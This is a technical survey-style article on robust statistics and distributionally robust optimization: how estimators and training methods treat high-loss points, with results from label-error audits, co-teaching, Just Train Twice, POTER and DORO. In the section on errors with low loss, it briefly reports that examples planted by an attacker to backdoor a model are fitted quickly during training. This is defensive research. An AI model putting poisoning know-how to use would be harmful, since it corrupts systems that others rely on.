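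Restricting the candidate distributions to a family can split the set of candidates in two. Chan and colleagues take data that are 70 percent normal around 0 and 30 percent normal around 5, both with standard deviation 1, and set ε = 0.3. A clean centre of 0 fits perfectly, since the adversary could have supplied the other 30 percent. A clean centre of 5 fits only if the adversary moved 30 percent of the mass and an unlucky sample also reversed the proportions. At ρ = 0.4, the set is two intervals, one around 0 and one around 5. Centres halfway between are less credible than either because few data points lie there.

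### How Huber's estimator fits in

To compare their set with classical methods, Chan and colleagues assume that the clean distribution has a known symmetric shape, an unknown centre and a log-concave density, meaning that the logarithm of the density is concave. The normal, logistic and Laplace distributions all satisfy this. Chan and colleagues then look for the narrowest fixed-width interval around an estimate that has the same guarantee as their set.

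The hardest case is again a pair of worlds that look alike, one centred at −Δ and the other at Δ. With clean normal data and a standard deviation of 1, the log-likelihood ratio of an observation x, for Δ against −Δ, is 2Δx, which grows with x. But when either world may be contaminated, an extreme observation could be contamination in both, so it is only weak evidence about the centre. In the least favourable pair of contaminated worlds, the log-likelihood ratio is therefore capped at some value k. Huber's estimator places the centre where these capped values sum to zero.

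Chan and colleagues prove that no continuous estimator can achieve the guarantee with a narrower fixed-width interval. If the analyst only wants the probability of missing θ to go to zero, however slowly, the median does equally well in the worst case. Without contamination, a version of the mean does equally well, and for normal data that version is the ordinary mean.

Starting from DRO's worst-case reasoning and assuming a family of distributions leads to an estimator that suppresses outliers. This strongly supports the view that the conflict between the two approaches comes from their assumptions, at least when the task is to estimate one number and the data are already contaminated.

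The half-width of Huber's interval equals the largest half-width that the minimal set can have, but the set can be smaller. For the least favourable data at ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.43, Huber's interval runs from −2 to 2, while the minimal set runs from −2 to −0.83 and from 0.83 to 2. The minimal set excludes zero, which is the estimate at the centre of Huber's interval, because the data spread too far on both sides of zero to be a lightly contaminated normal sample centred there.

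Data this awkward may not persist in a large sample, because contamination within the budget produces them only by chance. Chan and colleagues therefore also calculate how wide the minimal set can remain as the sample grows. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, its half-width can stay at 0.66, the same as for Huber's interval. With ρ = 0.4, it is eventually at most 1.48, compared with 1.8 for Huber's. With ρ = 0.9, it is eventually at most 2.27, while no fixed-width interval has the required guarantee.

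The minimal set is harder to compute because, once the analyst assumes a family, it is generally not convex. Chan and colleagues had to calculate its long-run width numerically on a grid, even for a single normal mean, whereas Huber's estimate requires only a simple convex minimization. For most analysts, the easier computation probably justifies the wider interval, but that interval hides that the data sometimes support two separate answers.

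### When most of the data may be bad

If ε reaches one half, we can't determine a single answer even when the family is fully known. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that Alice can then add a copy of the clean data shifted by any distance. If half the hospital's records are normally distributed around 10 days and half around 50, either half could be the clean one, and choosing between them at random gives the right answer half the time.

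Bad luck can create the same problem when ε is smaller. With ε = 0.1, the probability that at least half of n random draws are bad falls roughly like exp(−0.51n), so no fixed-width interval could have the guarantee at ρ = 0.9. Chan and colleagues prove that at this level of contamination, no finite width is enough once ρ reaches 0.51. Without contamination, a wide enough interval can make the probability of a miss fall as fast as the analyst wants.

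When more than half of the data are outliers, researchers settle for a short list of candidate estimates, at least one of which is close to the truth. This is called list-decodable learning. According to *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (2020), the idea comes from 1950s coding theory, in which a decoder that receives a very noisy message returns every original message that could have produced it.

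Let s = 1 − ε be the share of clean data. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017) describes an algorithm that returns a list of order 1/s candidates if the clean data have a standard deviation of at most 1 in every direction. One of the candidates lies within order 1/√s of the true mean, up to logarithmic factors. If only a tenth of the data are clean, the list has around ten candidates and the error is around three standard deviations, up to constant factors. Steinhardt and colleagues show that an analyst who must give one answer can pick from such a list at random and be close with probability at least s/2.

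A longer list can contain a more accurate candidate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that, for normal data with variance 1 in every direction, some list of at most exp(C · log²(1/s)/a²) candidates includes one within distance a of the true mean, where C is a constant. The list's length does not depend on the number of measurements per record, but it grows very quickly as a shrinks.

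*List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) mentions crowdsourcing as an application, since most respondents may be careless or malicious. Another application is finding the groups in a mixed population. Steinhardt and colleagues explain that an analyst can treat each group in turn as the clean data and everyone else as contamination. If the hospital sets s = 0.1 for its data, which is split 90 percent to 10 percent, an accurate list must have one entry near 10 and another near 50. The hospital then does not have to decide whether the 50s are errors or slow patients. To choose one number, it would need outside information, such as a few records checked by hand.

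### What DRO takes for granted

Robust statistics and DRO both require assumptions. DRO can leave the shape of the clean distribution unspecified, but it depends on several other conditions that an analyst may find just as hard to verify.

DRO assumes, among other things, that the reference sample is trustworthy, because the observed data form the centre of the ambiguity set. If the value of 50 is a typing error, CVaR with α = 0.2 still estimates 29 days for patients who need 10. Li and colleagues show how to solve one kind of DRO problem when an adversary has altered a fraction ε of the training data. Their error is of order √ε, but they also need a structural assumption, that the clean data have bounded variance in every direction.

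The analyst must also choose a radius ρ or a smallest protected share α, and more data from the same hospital would not reveal the right value.

The sample also has to cover the future population, because a divergence ball, as Blanchet and colleagues define it, contains only reweightings of the observed points. If the hospital had never recorded the 50-day value, no weights could raise the estimate above 12 days. For the same reason, DRO helped so little with typewritten digits when the training set had none. The sample needs enough variety within each minority group to represent that group's future members.

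A ball that allows unobserved values avoids this limitation but may allow too much. Within total variation distance ε, the adversary can move a fraction ε of the mass to the worst possible value. The worst-case loss is therefore at least

(1 − ε) · (average loss on the sample) + ε · (largest possible loss).

For squared loss with no limit on recovery times, the worst-case loss is infinite for every θ and every ε above zero. The min-max problem then has no useful solution, because all estimates are equally bad.

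Chan and colleagues show that this can happen even without contamination. They define their confidence set by the KL divergence from the sample to the candidate distribution, whereas KL-based reweighting uses the divergence from the candidate to the sample. A candidate that puts weight exp(−ρ) on the sample and the rest on any other value has a divergence of exactly ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the adversary can place 9.5 percent of the mass anywhere, so an unbounded loss again makes the worst case infinite.

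Limiting the distance that mass travels does not always keep the worst case finite either. Suppose the adversary has a Wasserstein radius of one day, so points may move by one day on average. Moving 1 percent of patients by 100 days uses the whole allowance and adds about 0.01 × 100² = 100 to the squared loss. Moving 0.1 percent by 1,000 days uses the same allowance and adds about 1,000. The adversary can make the loss arbitrarily large by moving ever fewer patients ever further. Li and colleagues note that this happens for every loss that grows at least as fast as the distance raised to some power above one. With absolute loss, both moves add at most one day, and the worst case stays finite.

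Zhu and colleagues list the usual remedies in DRO: assuming a bounded loss, replacing total variation with an f-divergence, or combining a Wasserstein ball with a loss that grows at most linearly. The table shows what must be finite for each type of ball around the true training distribution.

| Ambiguity set | Condition for a finite worst case |
|---|---|
| CVaR | finite average loss |
| Chi-square | finite average squared loss |
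| Kullback-Leibler reweighting | finite average of exp(ℓ/γ) for some γ > 0 |
| Wasserstein, average distance | finite average loss that grows at most linearly with distance |
| Total variation | finite largest loss |

When the adversary only reweights a sample, the worst-case loss is finite because it cannot exceed the largest observed loss. But if the condition in the table fails, the worst-case loss has no finite limit and tends to keep growing as the analyst collects more data. For example, suppose recovery times follow an exponential distribution, where the chance of a recovery longer than z days falls like exp(−z/10). The average of exp(z²/γ) is then infinite for every γ, so KL-based DRO with squared loss has an infinite worst case at any positive radius.

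With squared loss, these conditions restrict the tails of the data. The chi-square DRO objective exists only if the fourth moment of recovery times is finite, but that moment can be any size. Robust mean estimation can work with a bounded variance alone, but its error guarantee requires a numerical limit on that variance.

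## What high-loss points turn out to be in real data

How best to treat high-loss points depends partly on what they usually are, which researchers can check. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) describes two opposing assumptions in machine-learning research. Researchers who study noisy labels assume that low-loss examples are probably clean and train on those, while researchers who study group robustness assume that high-loss examples probably come from groups on which the model performs poorly and give them more weight.

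An example can be genuine or erroneous, and in either case its loss can be high or low.

| | High loss | Low loss |
|---|---|---|
| Erroneous | A mistyped recovery time, or a photograph of a dog labelled "cat" | An error that follows a pattern the model has learned |
| Genuine | A member of a rare group, or a case nobody could have predicted | A typical example |

A point's loss also depends on the model and on how long it has trained. A large network eventually fits nearly every training example, so researchers usually measure loss early in training or with a model that was not trained on the example.

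### Audits of standard data sets

In the best-known audit, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller searched ten widely used test sets for wrong labels. For each example, they used a model that had not trained on it to compare the probability of the recorded label with that of the most likely alternative. They estimated how many labels in each data set were wrong and flagged that number of examples, starting with those whose recorded label looked least likely. Five Mechanical Turk workers then judged each flagged example, or each of a random sample in the two largest data sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

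| Test set | Flagged examples checked | Confirmed wrong | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (the same, with 100 classes) | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 75% | 10.12% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

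Eight of the ten error rates lie between about 1 and 10 percent, in line with Huber's estimate for real data. On average, 51 percent of the flagged examples in a data set were wrong, so deleting everything flagged would typically have removed about one correct example for each error. Some of the correct examples were unusual views of ordinary things, such as an aeroplane photographed from its own cockpit. Confirmed errors did not always have an obvious correction. Workers agreed on the model's suggested label for only 1,428 of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet. For the rest, they thought both labels applied, thought neither did, or could not agree.

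The workers saw only flagged examples, so the audit missed any wrong label that the model also predicted. The average error rate of 3.3 percent is therefore a lower bound. There is evidence that such errors exist. On the mislabelled ImageNet examples, large networks matched the original wrong labels more often than small ones did, and the corrected labels less often. Many of the mistakes follow a pattern that a large network can learn.

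*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) studied people's judgements about which of two chatbot answers is better. It found that training on the most difficult examples made the model worse. To test whether wrong labels were to blame, it reversed the labels of the 40 percent of examples with the highest loss, but this did not help. Reversing labels corrects the wrong ones but spoils the right ones, so the result suggests that most of the difficult examples had correct labels, though a large minority could still have been wrong.

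### Training on low-loss examples

When labels are wrong at random, low loss is a useful sign of a correct label, because neural networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they memorize exceptions such as random errors. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) uses this to train two networks side by side. In each batch, each network picks the examples on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. The two start from different random parameters and make somewhat different mistakes, so neither simply reinforces its own bad choices. The share of examples they drop rises from zero to ε over the first ten passes through the data.

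On CIFAR-10 with half of the labels randomized, co-teaching reached 74.0 percent accuracy on clean test images, compared with 48.9 percent for standard training. With 20 percent label noise, co-teaching raised accuracy from 76.3 to 82.3 percent, and a method that estimates how often labellers confuse each pair of classes reached 84.6 percent.

Han and colleagues assumed that the noise rate ε was known. On MNIST with 50 percent noise, dropping 62.5 percent of the examples instead of 50 percent raised accuracy from 91.3 to 98.6 percent, even though some of the dropped examples must have been correct. MNIST has thousands of similar examples of each digit, so losing some of them does little harm.

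Losing correct examples can matter much more when some classes are rare. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested ten methods on seven medical data sets. One data set had images of nine tissue types, with similar numbers of each. When half of its labels were replaced by plausible wrong ones, Co-teaching's accuracy over the last passes of training was 86.5 percent, compared with 56.5 percent for standard training. With 20 percent random noise, both methods peaked at about 94 percent, so an analyst who stopped standard training at its peak would have done as well as with Co-teaching.

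On skin lesion images, co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare classes and classified none of their test images correctly. Classifiers are often unreliable on rare classes, and *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (2021) had pointed out that low loss indicates a clean label only if the classifier is already reliable.

### Rare examples that a model must memorize

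A genuine rare example can be valuable because nothing else in the data resembles it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured this with a memorization score for each training example:

Pr[a model trained with the example predicts its label] − Pr[a model trained without it predicts its label].

A score near 1 means the model gets the label right only if it was trained on that example. To estimate the scores, Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70 percent of the data, and compared the networks trained with each example to those trained without it.

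On ImageNet, about 32 percent of training examples had scores of at least 0.3. These included mislabelled, ambiguous and unusual images. Removing them all still lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

They then looked for pairs in which a memorized CIFAR-100 training image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test images, and 774 of those test images were paired with just one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2 percent of the training set, lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.1 to 45.4 percent. Overall accuracy fell only from 76.1 to 73.5 percent.

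The strongest of these effects usually came from near-duplicates, such as two photographs from the same series, which are an artefact of data collection. But more than 80 percent of the effects were weaker, and those mostly came from pairs showing similar-looking objects from different sources.

In earlier theoretical work, Feldman showed that a useful example can be statistically indistinguishable from a mislabelled one if it is the only member of its subpopulation in the sample. A learner must then memorize both to get close to the best possible accuracy. This argument favours keeping high-loss points when a data set has many rare cases and few errors. Feldman and Zhang think this is true of most data sets used to develop these algorithms.

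### What pruning does to difficult classes

Data pruning discards part of a training set to save computation. Many methods train a preliminary model and use it to score how difficult or uncertain each example is. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared several of these methods on image data, measuring the accuracy of the worst class as well as the average.

The Dynamic Uncertainty method keeps the examples whose predicted probabilities vary most during training. Models trained on the data it kept had arguably the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100, but when it kept only a tenth of the data, it removed some classes completely. The classes it cut most heavily were those on which a model trained on all the data was least accurate.

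Vysogorets and colleagues use a simple model to show why choosing individual examples by difficulty may not help difficult classes. Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions on a line, centred on −1 and 1, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. The classifier is a single threshold. The threshold with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8 percent of the narrow class and 12.1 percent of the wide one. A threshold of −1/3 misclassifies 9.1 percent of each, which is the lowest possible worst-class error.

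Average-loss training produces that threshold if the training set has half as many examples of the narrow class as of the wide one. The analyst can delete examples of the narrow class at random to reach that ratio. Deleting the points closest to each class's centre also removes more of the narrow class, but it leaves the threshold almost unchanged because the points near the boundary determine it. Vysogorets and colleagues therefore use error rates to decide how many examples of each class to keep, then choose those examples at random.

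*RCAP* (2026) reports that newer algorithms, which prune during training, still neglect the worst group. This can happen even when the classes are the same size. On CIFAR-10, for example, cats and dogs tend to have higher losses than other classes.

Recent theory supports keeping hard examples in one setting and discarding them in another. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) studies classification with P training examples and N input dimensions, where P is much larger than N. Keeping only the 2N hardest examples can reduce the error from order √(N/P) to order N/P. With a million examples and 100 dimensions, these rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, ignoring constants.

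*Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) describes the opposite result for two overlapping normal distributions, where discarding the points a classifier gets wrong and retraining on the rest improves accuracy. If each class has variance 1 in every direction, even the best classifier would misclassify about 21 percent of points. Many high-loss points can therefore be genuine but of little use for training, because they fell on the wrong side of the boundary by chance.

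### Upweighting the first model's mistakes

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) give mistakes more weight instead of discarding them. They train a first model for a limited number of passes, collect the training examples it misclassifies, and train a second model that sees each of those examples several times per pass. The training data need no group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the three data sets that Sagawa and colleagues used and for CivilComments, a toxic-comment detection task in which mentions of certain demographic groups are a misleading clue.

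| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Just Train Twice closed about three-quarters of the gap between average-loss training and group DRO. Its average accuracy was 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points lower than that of average-loss training on all four data sets.

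The worst group's share of the upweighted examples ranged from 2 percent on MultiNLI to 19 percent on Waterbirds, compared with about 1 percent of the training data in each case. On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified roughly 250 images. About 49 were waterbirds on land, and about half were waterbirds on water, whose background should have helped the model recognize them. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model got the waterbirds on water wrong because waterbirds are rare in the data overall.

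When Liu and colleagues replaced each upweighted image with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7 to 86 percent. The method therefore works mainly by changing group proportions, and it matters little which members get the extra weight. This fits the pruning model, where random deletion within a class worked better than choosing the easiest points.

It also helps explain why CVaR did worse. CVaR chooses a new set of high-loss points as the model changes, and on Waterbirds the worst group's share of that set varied between 1 and 10 percent. When Liu and colleagues made their own method update its set every 10 passes instead of every 50, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.6 to 77.1 percent.

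The method still needs some group labels to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy on the validation data, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5 percent on Waterbirds and 40.6 percent on CelebA. But a small labelled sample can be enough. On Waterbirds, 119 validation images worked as well as the full set, though half that number did not.

### Upweighting when some labels are wrong

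Random label errors quickly outnumber a small group. If 10 percent of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images have the wrong label, there are about 480 errors but only 56 images of waterbirds on land. The error fraction ε is then 10 percent and the group's fraction α is 1.2 percent, so a method that upweights high-loss points will mostly upweight errors.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) added random label errors to Waterbirds and CelebA and found that Just Train Twice mainly upweighted the mislabelled images, which the second model then memorized. An adversary that could upweight only groups definable by simple features did better, since randomly mislabelled images do not form such a group. *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023) likewise found that Just Train Twice did poorly on MultiNLI even at a low noise rate.

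*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests four newer or stronger methods under the same kind of noise. AFR upweights high-loss examples while retraining the last layer of a network. KNN-RAD first corrects labels that disagree with those of similar examples. POTER, the paper's own method, compares training examples with a small trusted sample and does not use the loss to set its weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy, where random guessing would score 50 percent.

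| Method | Waterbirds, no added noise | 10% | 30% | CelebA, no added noise | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 66.9% | 54.8% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 69.4% | 58.8% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 80.0% | 70.2% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 87.6% | 78.2% |

Group DRO failed even with group labels, probably because the class label helps define each group. About 3,500 Waterbirds images show landbirds on land. If 10 percent of them are mislabeled as waterbirds, about 350 landbirds join the group of waterbirds on land, which keeps only about 50 real ones. Group DRO then gives extra weight to a group made up mostly of mislabeled landbirds.

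Upweighting can help even when the data contain label noise. In a dataset of coloured digits where 25 percent of the labels are wrong by design, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 3.4 to 67.3 percent, according to figures that Jo and colleagues collected. The method's first model probably relies on colour, so its mistakes are mainly images whose colour conflicts with the label. Upweighting those images makes colour a less useful clue, even if some of their labels are wrong.

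### Errors with low loss

Models fit some erroneous examples easily. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) studied training examples that an attacker had planted to change a model's behaviour. For all nine attacks it tested, the average loss fell much faster on the planted examples than on clean ones in the first few passes through the data. The loss fell faster for more effective attacks. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found the same in most cases.

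A method that discards high-loss points will usually keep bad examples that the model fits well. It may even raise their share of the data by removing difficult genuine examples, as happened in the tests of Sever. CVaR gives these bad examples no weight while their loss is below its threshold, but this does not undo what the model has learned from them. If their loss rose above the threshold, they would gain weight again.

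Discarding low-loss examples is not a reliable defence either. Some planted examples have high losses even though their average loss is low, and after about 20 passes many clean examples have low losses too.

### Signals other than loss

If the analyst knows which group each example belongs to, there is no need to infer the group from the loss. Group labels help only if someone has identified the groups that matter and the labels are mostly right. The labels do not show which members of a group are errors.

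A small trusted sample can help with both problems. In POTER, Jo and colleagues build a reference distribution from validation images with correct class and group labels, drawing mostly on the rare groups. They then match training examples to reference examples as in the Wasserstein distance, but only within the same recorded class. Training examples far from every reference example in their recorded class get little weight. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird looks unlike the real waterbirds in the sample, so its weight is low even though its loss is high.

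This assumes that the trusted sample covers every group that matters, and that a pretrained network represents the images in a way that separates real waterbirds from landbirds. Jo and colleagues have no solution yet for groups missing from the sample. (Work on language models uses a related signal, the loss relative to that of a reference model.)

Agreement between models, as in co-teaching, helps if the models make different mistakes. Two networks with the same design and data may misjudge the same rare example and learn the same systematic error.

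A related approach checks whether an example's label matches those of its neighbours, the examples that a network represents similarly. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) uses neighbours to correct labels. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes TopoFilter, which keeps the largest connected cluster in each class and drops isolated examples. Both methods assume that most neighbours have correct labels, and TopoFilter could discard the only example of a rare subpopulation. When Jo and colleagues put all the label errors in the rare groups of Waterbirds, raising the noise in those groups from 10 to 60 percent cut KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy from 88.1 to 7.5 percent. POTER still reached 78.3 percent at 60 percent noise.

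The history of an example's loss or predictions can be more informative than a single measurement. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) notes that difficult but correctly labelled images can have losses as high as mislabelled ones early in training. Its method therefore retains an example if the model's confidence in the recorded label keeps rising relative to other labels. This assumes that the model gradually learns difficult examples and does not start learning the wrong labels in the same way.

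*Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) counts how often the model has misclassified each example so far. On CIFAR-10 with 40 percent noise, this count identified clean examples better than the current loss did. With one threshold, the loss's F-score (a combination of precision and recall) fell from 0.49 after 10 training passes to 0.29 after 60, as the network began to fit the wrong labels.

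Researchers disagree about what these histories mean. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) finds that predictions for mislabelled images mostly disagree with the recorded label throughout training, while predictions for difficult but correctly labelled images agree with it only some of the time. *D2ACE* (2026) relies on earlier findings of the opposite pattern, in which predictions for noisy examples change often and hard examples stay misclassified. It multiplies each example's loss by one minus the rate at which the example's prediction has recently changed. An example that the model always gets wrong would look mislabelled under the first account but keep its full weight under the second.

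The pattern may depend on how easily the network can memorize wrong labels and how long it trains. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) adds that four earlier studies of such per-example scores did not report whether the scores stayed the same across repeated training runs. An analyst can test the scores on a few hand-checked examples before using them.

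## Methods that discard some high-loss points and upweight others

Discarding high-loss points can erase a rare group, and upweighting them can make a model learn from errors. Several methods try to avoid both problems by suppressing some points and applying DRO to the rest. Hashimoto and colleagues used DRO to protect unknown groups but left open whether a method could do this and also resist outliers. Zhai and colleagues answered yes in 2021 with DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization).

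### Removing and adding bad points

Zhai and colleagues first tested whether outliers explain why DRO often does badly in practice. They trained models on 5,049 records from COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, to predict whether a person would reoffend within two years. They measured accuracy on four overlapping groups defined by race and sex.

A small neural network trained with CVaR or chi-square DRO did worse than one trained on the average loss, even on the worst group. Its test accuracy also fluctuated sharply during training. The DRO loss fell steadily on both training and test data, so a failing optimizer did not cause these problems.

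The researchers then trained a network on the average loss, removed the 200 records with the highest loss, and retrained from scratch. They did this five times, which removed 1,000 records. On the remaining 4,049, both DRO methods were stable and performed well. When the researchers flipped 20 percent of the remaining labels at random, average-loss training got slightly worse and both DRO methods got much worse.

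The label-flipping test is the stronger evidence because flipped labels are known errors, while many of the 1,000 removed records may have been correct. Even the best models in the study predicted only about 70 percent of outcomes correctly, so many people with accurate records probably had high losses. The removal test shows that DRO depends heavily on high-loss records, whether or not they are errors.

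### How DORO chooses its weights

DORO repeats four steps during training.

1. Draw a batch of n training examples and compute their losses.
2. Sort the losses and set aside the εn examples with the highest ones, rounding εn down.
3. Apply DRO to the other examples, by finding the threshold η that minimizes the dual form of the worst-case loss.
4. Take one gradient step to reduce that worst-case loss, then draw a new batch.

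On the CelebA photographs, the best version of DORO used CVaR with batches of 400, ε = 0.005 and α = 0.2. In each batch, it set aside the two images with the highest loss, divided the weight among the next 80 or so, and gave the rest none. As an image's loss rises, its weight goes from zero to about five times the normal weight and then back to zero. An image set aside in one batch can still get weight in a later one, so DORO never deletes data permanently.

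Working in batches makes the filter less precise. DORO sets aside two images from every batch, but if 0.5 percent of the images were bad, about 13 percent of batches would contain no bad images and about a third would contain three or more.

The objective behind these steps puts best-case and worst-case reweighting together:

min over θ of min over P′ of max over Q of the expected loss under Q.

Here P′ is any distribution that can remain after deleting a fraction ε of the training distribution, and Q is any distribution in the ambiguity set around P′. For a given θ, the P′ that minimizes the objective keeps the fraction 1 − ε with the lowest loss. When ε = 0, the objective is ordinary DRO. When the ambiguity set is the one for CVaR with α = 1, the objective is the trimmed loss.

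Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records of recovery time, of which 900 show 10 days, 90 show 50 days for patients who recovered slowly, and 10 show 500 days because of typing errors. The plain mean is 18.5 days. Minimizing the CVaR of the squared error with α = 0.1 gives an estimate of 59 days, longer than any patient took. DORO with ε = 0.01 drops the ten errors and gives 30 days, the same as CVaR on clean data.

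The method works here because the errors are more extreme than the slow patients' times. Suppose instead that 980 records show 10 days, ten slow patients took 50 days, and ten erroneous records show 30 days. With ε = α = 0.01, DORO drops the slow patients and upweights the errors, so its estimate is 20 days, compared with 30 for plain CVaR.

### The guarantee and its moment condition

Zhai and colleagues assume Huber's mixture model of contamination and a nonnegative loss. They also assume that, on clean data, the loss of the fitted model has a finite moment of order 2k. Let σ be the 2k-th root of that moment, so that σ is the root-mean-square loss when k = 1. If θ minimizes the DORO objective exactly, its worst-case loss on clean data exceeds the lowest possible one by at most a constant times

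- σ · ε^(1 − 1/(2k)) for CVaR, and
- σ · ε^(1/2 − 1/(2k)) for chi-square DRO, which requires k > 1.

With k = 2 and ε = 0.01, these powers of ε are 0.03 and 0.32. Chi-square DRO is more sensitive to contamination because it squares large losses.

The proof compares the clean distribution P₀ with the distribution P′ that DORO selects. Each is what remains after deleting a fraction ε of the training distribution, so the total variation distance between them is at most ε/(1 − ε). The moment condition limits how much of the clean worst-case loss can come from the part they do not share. Since P₀ is one of the candidates for P′, the minimum worst-case loss over the candidates cannot exceed the worst-case loss on clean data.

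For CVaR with k = 1, the proof gives an explicit bound on the excess of

(2σ/α) · √(ε/(1 − ε)).

With ε = 0.005 and α = 0.2, the bound is 0.71σ. With the same ε and α set to the size of CelebA's smallest group, about 0.85 percent of the data, it is 16.6σ. The second value is uninformative because a nonnegative loss with root-mean-square σ always has a CVaR of at most σ/√α, which is 10.8σ for a group of that size. The bound improves on this limit only if ε is below roughly a quarter of α. A stronger moment assumption raises that threshold, but never above α.

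Zhai and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on these powers of ε in general. Suppose one model has zero loss on all but a fraction ε of the data and a large loss on the rest, while another has a moderate loss on everything. The second model has the lower CVaR if that fraction is genuine, but the first is perfect if it is contamination. No estimator can tell these cases apart, because the training data are the same in both.

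Another result shows that for any θ, whether or not it minimizes the objective, the worst group's loss is at most three times the DORO loss or (3σ/α) · √(ε/(1 − ε)), whichever is larger.

### Results on three data sets

Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments. For CelebA, they combined eight attributes, such as sex, age and hair style, with the two hair-colour classes to form 16 overlapping groups, so their CelebA figures are not comparable with those from the four-group version. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy.

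| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 69.3 / 68.8% | 95.0 / 53.9% | 92.0 / 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.5 / 68.2% | 82.8 / 66.4% | 89.1 / 63.9% |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.4 / 69.1% | 92.9 / 72.2% | 90.5 / 68.0% |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.9 / 67.3% | 83.9 / 67.8% | 90.1 / 65.6% |
| Chi-square DORO | 69.6 / 69.2% | 82.2 / 68.3% | 90.1 / 67.2% |

DORO had higher worst-group accuracy than the matching DRO method in all six comparisons. The clearest gain was for CVaR on CelebA, where average accuracy also rose by ten points. Several other gains were small compared with the variation between runs. On CelebA, for instance, chi-square DORO raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.6 points, with confidence intervals of about two to three points either way, and lowered average accuracy by 1.7 points.

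Each method in the table used its own best settings. When plain CVaR and CVaR-DORO both used α = 0.2, their worst-group accuracies on CelebA were 49.9 percent and 72.2 percent, respectively. The only difference was that DORO discarded two images from each batch of 400.

DORO also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average test accuracy during training fell from 11.5 to 4.0 points for CVaR and from 8.9 to 1.6 for chi-square DRO. It was 0.7 for average-loss training. Worst-group accuracy still varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 16.8 points for CVaR-DORO.

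### Choosing a model without group labels

Because accuracy varied so much during training, the results depend on which version of the model the analyst keeps. Zhai and colleagues kept the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, and measuring this requires group labels. They also tried three rules that need no group labels. The next table gives the worst-group test accuracy on CelebA under each rule, with α = 0.2 for all the DRO methods.

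| Method | Best worst group (needs labels) | Highest average accuracy | Lowest CVaR | Lowest CVaR-DORO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 53.9% | 45.8% | 44.8% | 44.5% |
| CVaR | 49.9% | 39.3% | 38.7% | 38.8% |
| CVaR-DORO | 72.2% | 45.4% | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Chi-square DRO | 63.4% | 20.7% | 21.4% | 25.5% |
| Chi-square DORO | 65.4% | 22.1% | 29.8% | 23.6% |

Average-loss training did best under all three model-selection rules that did not use group labels. DORO's advantage on CelebA therefore depended on group labels, even though the training algorithm never used them. That dependence weakens Zhai and colleagues' positive answer to Hashimoto and colleagues' question, which concerned unidentified groups. Zhai and colleagues call model selection an open problem and argue that, without assumptions about the groups, no rule can be provably better than choosing the model with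 the highest average accuracy.

### Which points the filter may have dropped

The other weakness is that the method is sensitive to ε, the fraction of points it discards. With α = 0.2, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose as ε increased from zero, peaked at ε = 0.005, and then fell. Zhai and colleagues suggest that about 0.5 percent of the data set is noise and that the best ε is close to the noise level.

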